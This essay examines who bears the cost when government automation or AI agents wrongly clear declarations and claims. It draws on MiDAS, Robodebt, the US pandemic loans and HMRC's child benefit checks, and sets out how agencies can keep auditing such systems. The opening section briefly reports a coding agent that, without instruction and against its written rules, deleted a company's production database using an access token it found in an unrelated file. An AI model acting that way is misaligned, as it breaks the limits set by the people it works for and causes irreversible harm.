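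The American remarks came from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa (2026) cautions in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court ruling yet backs this view. Brinsa also describes a case that fits this view poorly, in which a coding agent, without being told to, deleted a small company's production database against its written safety rules, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

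Ferguson has also argued for limits on developers' liability. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed penalising Rytr merely because customers might use its writing tool to produce fake reviews. The FTC dropped its order against the company in 2025. His remarks in Austin therefore better support the view that a company must answer for what it directs its own agent to do than the view that model companies must pay for every misuse of their models.

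The FTC polices businesses, so it could investigate a vendor that exaggerated its agent's accuracy, but it can't order US customs to compensate anyone. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants that built, altered or deployed an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the AI, according to PYMNTS. That doesn't help a claimant if the agency has immunity. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should face enforceable accountability for their own AI and their vendors' AI. Making agencies pay compensation would usually require a change in immunity law.

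Some laws also depend on what a person intended. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents for this reason. Customs fraud raises the same difficulty. If a broker's AI agent invents a country of origin and nobody at the firm knows, the government may be able to prove negligence but not fraud.

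### The trader or claimant who benefited

The importer is usually the best party to pursue for unpaid duty. US customs must show a false statement or omission that mattered to the entry. In a negligence case, the importer then has to prove that it took reasonable care. The government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

Suppose the filament shop underpaid duty by $500 on goods worth $10,000. It owes the $500 plus a penalty of up to twice the unpaid duty for negligence ($1,000), four times for gross negligence ($2,000), or the full value of the goods for fraud ($10,000). Customs generally has five years from the violation to act, or five years from discovering it in cases of fraud. The False Claims Act also allows triple damages against companies that knowingly avoid duty. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, which gives a competitor or former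 employee a reason to report a wrong clearance.

But if the shop described the filament honestly and took reasonable care over the code, it has committed no violation. Once the period for reassessing the entry ends, the treasury bears the loss.

AI agents could give dishonest traders a new defence. Under a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, if the government pays a claim despite actually knowing that the claimant broke a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter to the payment. An importer might argue that the agency's agent read the document revealing the problem and released the goods anyway. A court would then have to decide whether the government "knows" what only its software has read. It should probably rule that the government does not, because otherwise an agency would lose money by letting its agent read more documents.

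Collecting the money is often harder than winning the case. US importers must hold a bond, usually worth 10% of their yearly duties and at least $50,000, so that an insurer pays if they don't. But a shell company can run up a debt much larger than its bond and disappear. GAO found about $2.3 billion in unpaid bills for anti-dumping and similar duties in 2015.

People who receive benefits by mistake are easier to find, but recovering the money from them can be unfair. The US Social Security Administration can waive repayment if the recipient was not at fault and repaying would cause hardship. The British government can recover overpaid Universal Credit even when the mistake was entirely its own, so a claimant who answered every question truthfully may have to repay money that an AI agent wrongly approved.

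### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system shows how these claims work in practice, although its errors were wrong refusals and penalties rather than wrong clearances. In October 2013 the state launched MiDAS, software that cost about $47 million and used fixed rules, not an AI agent, to look for fraud in unemployment claims.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If they differed, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. Claimants who didn't reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

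The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that 93% did not involve fraud. A wider review found that 85% of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The state refunded about $21 million.

Claimants sued the state in 2015. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had taken, argued that it had deprived him of property without due process, which the state constitution forbids. The state first replied that he had sued too late, then that the constitution gave him no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, the latter by four votes to three. The state agreed to pay $20 million to roughly 3,000 people, an average of under $7,000 each before legal fees. A judge approved the settlement in 2024, about a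 decade after the first false accusations.

Another group sued agency officials and three contractors, Fast Enterprises, SAS and CSG, in federal court. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects state officials unless they violated a clearly established right. An appeals court let the main claim against the officials proceed in 2019, but in 2023 it ruled for the remaining defendants. State taxpayers therefore paid most of the compensation.

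Bauserman could sue because the state had taken his money. People harmed by a wrong clearance usually can't make that argument. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse but left him at home. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the county had not violated his right to due process, because the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. A child harmed by a school worker whom a state agency had wrongly cleared would face the same obstacle.

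## How does unchecked automation become permanent?

An agency that rarely has to pay for wrong clearances has little financial reason to count them. Its automation may then remain unverified, meaning nobody has independently measured how often it is wrong. The best time to measure is during a trial, while officers still do the same work and can compare their decisions with the agent's. If the agency skips that comparison, the trial can become the normal way of working, and going back gets harder every year.

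### Six steps from trial to routine

Suppose the invented customs office starts with a three-month trial in which its agent clears 1,000 simple declarations a day. The trial could become permanent like this:

1. Managers judge the trial by its speed, because release times have dropped from hours to seconds.
2. Wrong clearances go unreported, because the importers who benefit don't complain.
3. The finance ministry takes the expected saving out of next year's budget.
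4. Officers who used to check routine declarations retire or change jobs, and nobody updates the manual procedure.
5. The office signs a long contract and connects its databases to the vendor's platform, so leaving would be expensive.
6. The agent's past decisions become the standard for judging new ones.

There is good evidence that governments reward fast adoption. The UAE, for example, assesses its ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents. Prendergast's model explains why wrong clearances go unreported, since the people who benefit from them have no reason to complain.

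Governments also count savings before a trial has finished. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), won funding in the autumn 2024 budget to expand a new check on child benefit while the pilot was still running, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In *Rewiring the state* (2026), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticises optimistic forecasts more generally, such as a supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digital government, and warns that they encourage civil servants to believe over-optimism will be rewarded.

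There is weaker evidence that staff shortages or supplier contracts make unchecked automation permanent. HMRC dropped a manual check because it lacked experienced staff, but automation had not caused the shortage. The parliamentary committee lists dependence on a few large technology suppliers as a barrier to reform, and the Post Office still uses a version of Horizon 27 years after its launch. Neither example shows that a contract stopped an agency from measuring errors.

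The last step is an inference, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the developer tests each new version of the agent against the 95,000 clearances that the old version made on one day, 475 of which were wrong. A version that repeats all of them scores 100%. A better version that stops 400 of the wrong clearances, and changes nothing else, scores lower:

94,600 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 99.6%

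The test counts the improvement as 400 new errors, and the developer might adjust the new version until they disappear. The office could avoid this by having officers rework a random sample from the original documents and using their answers as the standard.

The sequence as a whole is an inference too. Three real cases each fit some of the steps and not others.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, although government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. The software took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits, and truthfully reported no income in the second half. The software would divide A$26,000 by 26 and assume she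 had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she couldn't explain the difference, the government would demand money back.

In 2014, the Department of Social Services received internal legal advice that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, according to royal commission findings quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The anti-corruption commission itself found that a senior official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department during the drafting.

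The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The package went through cabinet "with remarkable speed", according to the royal commission's overview (reposted by Barnold Law, 2023). LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by Christmas 2016 the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week.

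People did complain, and in January 2017 the government paused the scheme to fix some of its problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The inquiry might have stopped Robodebt, but it gave officials a reason to continue because the Ombudsman depended on them for information.

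A tribunal also rejected averaging in many cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that officials report significant rulings to senior staff and that the tribunal publish them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it broke the law.

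Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). That Federal Court judgment approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved only A$406 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. Running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, so it lost about A$565 million overall, according to royal commission figures that the minister Bill Shorten quoted.

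Robodebt is strong evidence that promised savings can keep bad automation going. It provides no evidence about vendor contracts, because officials designed the scheme themselves. It also used a fixed rule rather than an AI agent. Its victims knew they had received a demand, and many fought it, whereas people rarely challenge wrong clearances.

### US pandemic loans

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns threatened to bankrupt millions of American businesses within weeks. The Small Business Administration (SBA) responded with two large programmes. In the Paycheck Protection Program, private lenders made loans that the government would forgive if the business spent the money mainly on wages. Applicants certified that they were eligible, and the law protected lenders that relied on those certifications. In the second programme, an expanded version of its disaster programme, the SBA made the loans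 itself.

The SBA normally required two employees to approve each disaster loan. It dropped that rule, had a contractor's software screen applications, and let employees approve them in batches. Congress had barred the agency from requiring tax returns for these loans, so the software had little independent evidence that a business existed.

The SBA's inspector general warned about the risk of fraud in April 2020, before most of the money had gone out. By July, banks were reporting suspicious deposits from the disaster loans. The SBA's leadership replied that the inspector general was overstating the risk.

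In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that the two programmes had paid more than $200 billion to potentially fraudulent borrowers, at least 17% of the roughly $1.2 trillion they paid out. About $136 billion of it was in disaster loans and $64 billion in the Paycheck Protection Program. The office had searched the loan data for warning signs, such as foreign internet addresses and bank accounts that appeared on several applications.

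The SBA thought this method greatly exaggerated the problem. It estimated $36 billion, less than a fifth as much, and attributed most of that to the first nine months, before it tightened its checks. The inspector general counted loans with signs of potential fraud, while the SBA counted only those it considered likely to be fraudulent after further review. For example, ten applications from the same internet address could come from a criminal inventing companies or an accountant filing for real clients. Investigating a random sample of loans using the original evidence would narrow the range of estimates, but years later many of the records and borrowers are hard to find.

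Even by the lower estimate, wrong clearances happened on an enormous scale. But if approval had been slower, some honest businesses would have closed while they waited. The emergency methods were also temporary. The SBA added checks before approval in 2021, including tax records for disaster loans, and both programmes closed to new applicants by the end of that year. The case supports the claim that silence about errors and pressure for speed let wrong clearances accumulate, but not the claim that such automation becomes permanent.

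### Britain's child benefit checks

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC might not contact a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Parents who left without telling HMRC could therefore keep receiving the benefit for years.

To find claimants who had gone abroad, HMRC asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger records. In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and investigated 4,183 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff checked payroll tax records and removed 527 people who appeared to have jobs in Britain. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 while it made enquiries, and found that 2,245 of them, or 61%, were ineligible.

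The pilot found 2,245 ineligible people in a random sample of 200,000, which suggests there were about 77,000 among all 6.9 million families. HMRC also stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them, or 39% of those it suspended.

HMRC then expanded a different process from the one it had tested. Experienced staff were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and dropped the initial payroll check, which it considered too difficult for them. It sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions to everyone whose records showed travel to the European Economic Area. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC noticed only after the rollout began.

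At a workshop, staff had decided to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form. No senior official was responsible for the whole project. A cross-government board approved wider use of the data in July 2025 without hearing about these changes. The board had seen good results from the pilot, but those results no longer reflected HMRC's plans.

From August to October 2025, HMRC stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 people. Staff made each decision to suspend, so only the selection of cases was automated. The passenger records used to select them included flights that people had booked but never taken. One family was flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others who were flagged had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by road from the Republic of Ireland.

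Claimants made 132 calls about the checks in the week of September 15 and 3,205 in the week of October 27. MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, HMRC stopped opening new cases, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By mid-November, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

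This quick reversal depended on conditions that wrong clearances usually lack. People who lost money noticed at once and contacted HMRC, journalists or their MPs, while overpayments to families abroad could go unnoticed for years. HMRC still had the payroll records and could train new staff within weeks to read them. It could also stop the checks without stopping child benefit for everyone else. But if the invented customs office switched off its agent, officers would have to handle 95,000 declarations a day, and goods would pile up at the border.

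The early figures on how many suspensions were wrong turned out to be misleading. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs the monthly results:

| Month | Cases closed | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

In December, 92% of the suspensions appeared to have been wrong, but by July the figure was 61%. Eligible families had hurried to prove their eligibility, while many of those who had moved away never replied, so HMRC closed their cases later. It treated people who did not respond to letters or calls as having left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Some of them may have been eligible, so the July figure could understate the share of wrong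 suspensions.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. A separate team reviewed how staff handled every case, and claimants had at least a month to reply before losing any money. By September the checks had become a normal part of HMRC's work. Marks expects them to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. HMRC hopes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel data, with new safeguards. That may well be sensible, but it shows how a savings forecast in an old budget can keep influencing a system's design after the system's flaws have become public.

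### When applicants use agents too

Agencies may also come to depend on automation because the number of applications keeps growing. An AI agent can help people find a benefit they didn't know about, fill in the form and appeal a refusal. This is good for people who are entitled to help but find the paperwork too hard, but it can overwhelm an office funded on the assumption that many of them would never apply.

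*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for evidence that this is happening. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. It defines agents broadly, including ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

The researchers used language models to search 12 countries and 13 areas of government, and found 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked the results. 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified, and government officials had attributed the change to AI in 69% of them.

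Most of this flooding came from text that AI made easy to produce. In 87% of the cases, AI helped people write sophisticated documents, and they generally did the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts blamed AI for much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people applied for disability benefits with fake medical certificates made by AI.

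The study can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the increases started before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The study could also have missed many cases, because officials can often recognise a long AI-written letter, but a short form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Customs declarations are mostly short, structured fields, so a flood of them would be hard to attribute to AI.

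Suppose declarations at the invented customs office rise from 100,000 to 130,000 a day, while its officers can still handle only 5,000. The agent now clears 125,000. If it still gets 0.5% wrong, wrong clearances rise from 475 to 625 a day:

125,000 × 0.005 = 625

The office would also need 30% more officers than before to return to manual work. If it moved officers from sampling to the queue, it would know less about its errors just as they were increasing.

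Governments explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in a quarter of all cases, and nearly all of these tools handle a single step, such as detecting fake certificates. In 17% they made it harder to submit requests. Japanese officials, for example, used internet addresses to block some comments on an energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, limits on requests and similar barriers to stop most surges, so a surge doesn't force an agency to hand its decisions to an AI agent. But these barriers tend to deter people who are poor or less comfortable with technology, and they do little to stop fraudsters who expect a large payment.

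### Did anyone measure the errors that people made?

Governments also lost large sums before AI agents existed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, and MPs said its plans gave too little attention to staff mistakes (Dunton, *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, 2026). Auditors have qualified the department's accounts for almost four decades because of fraud and error (Credit Connect, *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*, 2026). Across the whole UK government, fraud and error cost an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year (Global Government Forum, *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, 2026).

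Given these figures, it is unreasonable to demand that an agent be perfect before an agency may use it. But they are not error rates for human officials, because they include cases where claimants lied or forgot to report a change, and modern benefit systems already do some of the work by computer. The department knows that Britain's overpayments come to about 3.3% because it investigates a random sample of claims every year. Measurement can also bring unwelcome results. When HMRC adopted a more accurate way to estimate fraud and error in child benefit in 2023–24, the estimate went up.

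Automation can make errors easier to count. The customs office could run 1,000 old declarations through the agent before and after an update and compare the results. It can't run the same test on an officer, who can't forget the earlier decisions. Software errors also tend to follow a pattern. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for the people affected and repay them. Michigan could do much the same with MiDAS's fraud findings. If thousands of officials had each made different mistakes, finding the victims would have taken far longer.

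By March 2026 the British government had published only 125 records of the algorithmic tools it uses, 11 of which mentioned fraud detection, according to GB News' *Fraud costing taxpayers up to £81BILLION a year*. The responsible department acknowledged that many records were missing. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the country consider giving an independent body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise, so that the finance department could test them.

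Once officers stop clearing routine declarations, the customs office can still test the agent, but it may never find out whether the officers did the work better.

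## Can an agency audit an agent once its own experts have gone?

To check a clearance, an auditor has to work out the right answer without relying on the agent. For the plastic filament, that means knowing that the tariff notes put form before material. Someone who doesn't know this can confirm that the agent read the invoice and cited a note, but not that it chose the right code. Even if the agent explains its choice, the auditor needs expertise to judge whether the explanation is correct.

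Rechecking paperwork shows only how often the agent misreads it. If a smuggler's invoice describes weapon parts as filament, even an excellent tariff specialist working from the invoice will agree with the agent. To measure errors of this kind, customs has to open some boxes at random before it releases them.

### How many clearances would people have to recheck?

Suppose officers at the invented customs office rework 3,000 of the agent's clearances, chosen at random, and find no errors. The agent may still make some, because the sample could have missed them by luck. If the agent were wrong 0.1% of the time, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct clearances in a row would be about 5%:

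0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably below 0.1%. This limit comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of checks that found nothing. But even a rate of 0.1% would mean 95 wrong clearances a day.

It takes many more checks to estimate an error rate precisely. Suppose the agent is wrong about 0.5% of the time, and the office wants an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the truth. At the usual 95% level of confidence, which is where the 1.96 comes from, it needs this many rechecks:

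1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 19,100

At half an hour each, the rechecks take 9,550 hours, or about a year's work for six auditors. Handling the agent's 95,000 daily clearances by hand at the same pace would take 47,500 hours a day, or nearly 6,000 officers working eight-hour days. The office can give up almost all of its manual work and still audit the agent well, provided that it keeps a few people who know how to do so.

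Auditing is harder for small agencies because the number of rechecks needed falls much more slowly than the number of cases. A permit office with the same error rate that issued 10,000 permits a year would have to recheck about 6,600 of them to reach the same precision. It might have to accept a rougher estimate or share auditors with other cities.

Updates are a problem even for a large office. If the vendor changes the model every month, a yearly estimate averages the results of twelve versions. Spreading the 19,100 rechecks evenly gives about 1,600 a month, and each monthly estimate could be off by about 0.35 percentage points, so an apparent rise from 0.5% to 0.8% might be chance. The office would do better to save part of its auditing time for the weeks after a major update.

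A random sample is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If the agent wrongly clears weapon parts once a day, the yearly sample would include such a case about once every five years. The office also needs investigators who follow tips and suspicious patterns, although it can't estimate the overall error rate from what they find.

### How lost skill can hide a rise in errors

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error in the transactions they review. The share they find is their detection rate, which can fall when experienced staff leave. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen over several years.

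| | Before the experts leave | After they leave |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Auditors' detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Measured error rate | 0.45% | 0.40% |
| Wrong clearances a day | 475 | 760 |

The office would report that the agent had improved, even though the number of wrong clearances had risen by 60%. Checking more cases would not help, because the same auditors would miss the same share of errors.

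Auditors can also mark correct clearances as wrong. Correct clearances outnumber wrong ones by about 200 to 1, so auditors who fault one correct clearance in 200 would roughly double the measured error rate. An experienced colleague should therefore recheck each supposed error before the office counts it.

The office can measure the detection rate by slipping declarations with known errors into the auditors' queue. If the auditors find 50 of 100 planted errors, and the measured error rate is 0.40%, the office can correct its estimate:

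0.40% ÷ 0.50 = 0.80%

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and creating such errors takes an expert. The office should ask its experts to create them before they leave, and to write down why each answer is right. Someone would still need to maintain the collection, since tariff rules and fraud schemes change.

### Do people lose skills when software does the work?

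*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that people need experience of doing a job themselves to supervise software that does it. The paper considers industrial plants and aircraft, where software does the routine work and people watch it and take over when something goes wrong. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators who once ran a plant by hand can use those skills to supervise the software, but their successors never get the chance to develop them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

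Bainbridge's point about practice applies well to customs, where officers also learn from cases and from finding out when they were wrong. Her point about monitoring applies less well to auditors. She thought that people who monitor a computer have an "impossible task" if it makes decisions faster, and weighs more factors, than they can follow. That is a serious problem for anyone watching the agent live, but an auditor works afterwards and can spend half an hour on one declaration and look up the rules.

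The closest parallel to office work is an accounting firm whose accountants depended on software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm removed the software, the accountants struggled to do the work by hand, and clients suffered serious disruption, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), the original case study, found that neither workers nor managers may notice the loss of skill while it is happening. One firm can't show how common the problem is, but an agency could easily miss the same loss, because staff have no occasion to find out what they have forgotten while the software works.

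#### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how well the doctors performed without it before and after its introduction.

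In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex.

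A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while they had the software, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start.

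Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish study is more relevant than the Norwegian one to an agency that keeps its agent running, because its auditors would never have a period without the agent in which to recover.

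Neither study tests what happens when people stop doing the work. The doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, while officers whose agent clears 95% of declarations may go years without classifying an ordinary shipment. Those officers could lose more skill than either study could detect. They might also lose less, because spotting a growth in a moving image is a fast visual skill, while classifying filament depends more on written rules that an officer can reread.

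The medical evidence is also still limited. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) covered only six doctors, but those who trained with the software later did better on their own.

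#### Programmers who learned with AI

An agency also needs to know whether people who join after the agent arrives can learn the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this question in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by asking 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

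The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower on average and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required people to find out why code was wrong. The researchers think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. A customs auditor's job is more like debugging than writing code.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. People who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain its code, averaged 65% or more, while those who mostly left it to write or fix the code averaged below 40%. Each group had between two and seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the comparison can't show that asking for explanations caused the better scores.

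Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but it covers a much shorter period. The tasks took at most 35 minutes, and the quiz followed immediately. A new customs officer has months to learn and will have supervisors. But the officer may have less reason to engage with each case, because the agent handles whole files alone instead of answering questions. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did.

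Other research suggests that the damage depends on how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, although they may have asked more often because they found the puzzles harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement in most users, but not in those linked to elite contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who have really learned. A customs office could similarly require new auditors to pass a test without the agent.

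Ordinary performance figures may not show in time that an agency is losing the expertise it needs for audits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use in workplaces are much better evidence of how people use their existing skills than of whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. At the customs office, audits could look fine until the last experienced officers leave.

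### Who is leaving, and who is arriving?

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support for it, so agents would have to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

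Rojas's conditions include giving agents minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between those networks and outside systems. He also wants staff to monitor the networks and tools continuously. He would like vendors to improve their products and the country to agree on some regulation.

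These security conditions are sensible and limit what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach, but most of them don't address whether its decisions are right. An agent that can only release goods can still release the wrong ones. If it also reports on its own work, the report will show a wrong clearance as correct. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands over the gun is still responsible for what happens.

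The shortage Rojas described is real. About one in five US government workers has left since President Trump's second term began, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026). An analysis found that agencies had replaced 20,600 of those who took deferred resignation, the government's offer to staff who agreed to quit (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disputed the findings and said that about 85% of these departures had not led to a replacement. OPM has itself shrunk by a third (Heckman, 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*).

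An agency's ability to audit depends more on which people it lacks than on how many. *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* (Akram, 2026) argues that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. Hiring data support this. Overall, departures had returned to about their usual rate in 2026 and hiring was about a quarter below normal, but *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that some specialist jobs had almost no recruits.

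| | Hired January–August 2026 | Usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners of veterans' disability claims | 6 | About 1,000 |
| Tax agency revenue agents | 1 | About 370 |
| Food inspectors | 1 | Nearly 300 |
| Permanent staff at the Treasury as a whole | About 200 | More than 6,000 |

About 2,600 claims examiners have left since January 2025. Examiners decide whether a veteran's claim is valid, so they could also tell whether an agent had decided it correctly. The tax agency has hired 822 tax examiners, but all but one are temporary or on fixed terms. Temporary staff may lack the necessary experience, as Britain's tax authority found with its child benefit checks.

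None of these figures covers customs or shows that AI caused the cuts. An agency can lose its experts for political or budgetary reasons and then adopt agents because it has too few people left. It would start using them without the staff who could have compared the agents' work with their own.

Some effects of losing staff are easy to see. A Brookings analysis found that cuts at the tax agency led to slower processing and worse phone service in the 2026 tax season, according to The Civil Service Archive. Taxpayers are much less likely to notice when auditors become worse at finding mistakes.

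#### A technical office at the Treasury

The Treasury has hired few people overall, but it has built a new team of experts. It chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which decides whether foreign investments threaten national security. In its report on 2025, CFIUS describes a new Office of Research and Analysis whose scientists, engineers and data experts examine these investments. The law firm HSF Kramer sees this as an effort to build independent technical expertise, and says the Treasury plans to expand its staff and technical capabilities further.

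The office shows that a government can still create expert positions when it considers a decision important enough, but not that the same approach would work for every clearance. The committee handled 347 transactions in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). The invented customs office's agent clears that many in about five minutes. Expertise also needs steady funding. Visits to check that companies were keeping their promises to the committee fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which Paul, Weiss thinks probably reflects interruptions in government funding.

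But a customs office needs only enough experts to audit about 52 clearances a day, and a small permanent team like the Treasury's could do that.

### Ways to keep an independent check

The most useful safeguard is probably a permanent random sample of cases that people decide from start to finish. The office's computer would pick 52 declarations a day and send officers the original documents without the agent's answer. The agent would also process them, but only the officers' decisions would take effect. The office could then estimate the agent's error rate by comparing the two sets of answers, and the officers would keep practising on ordinary cases.

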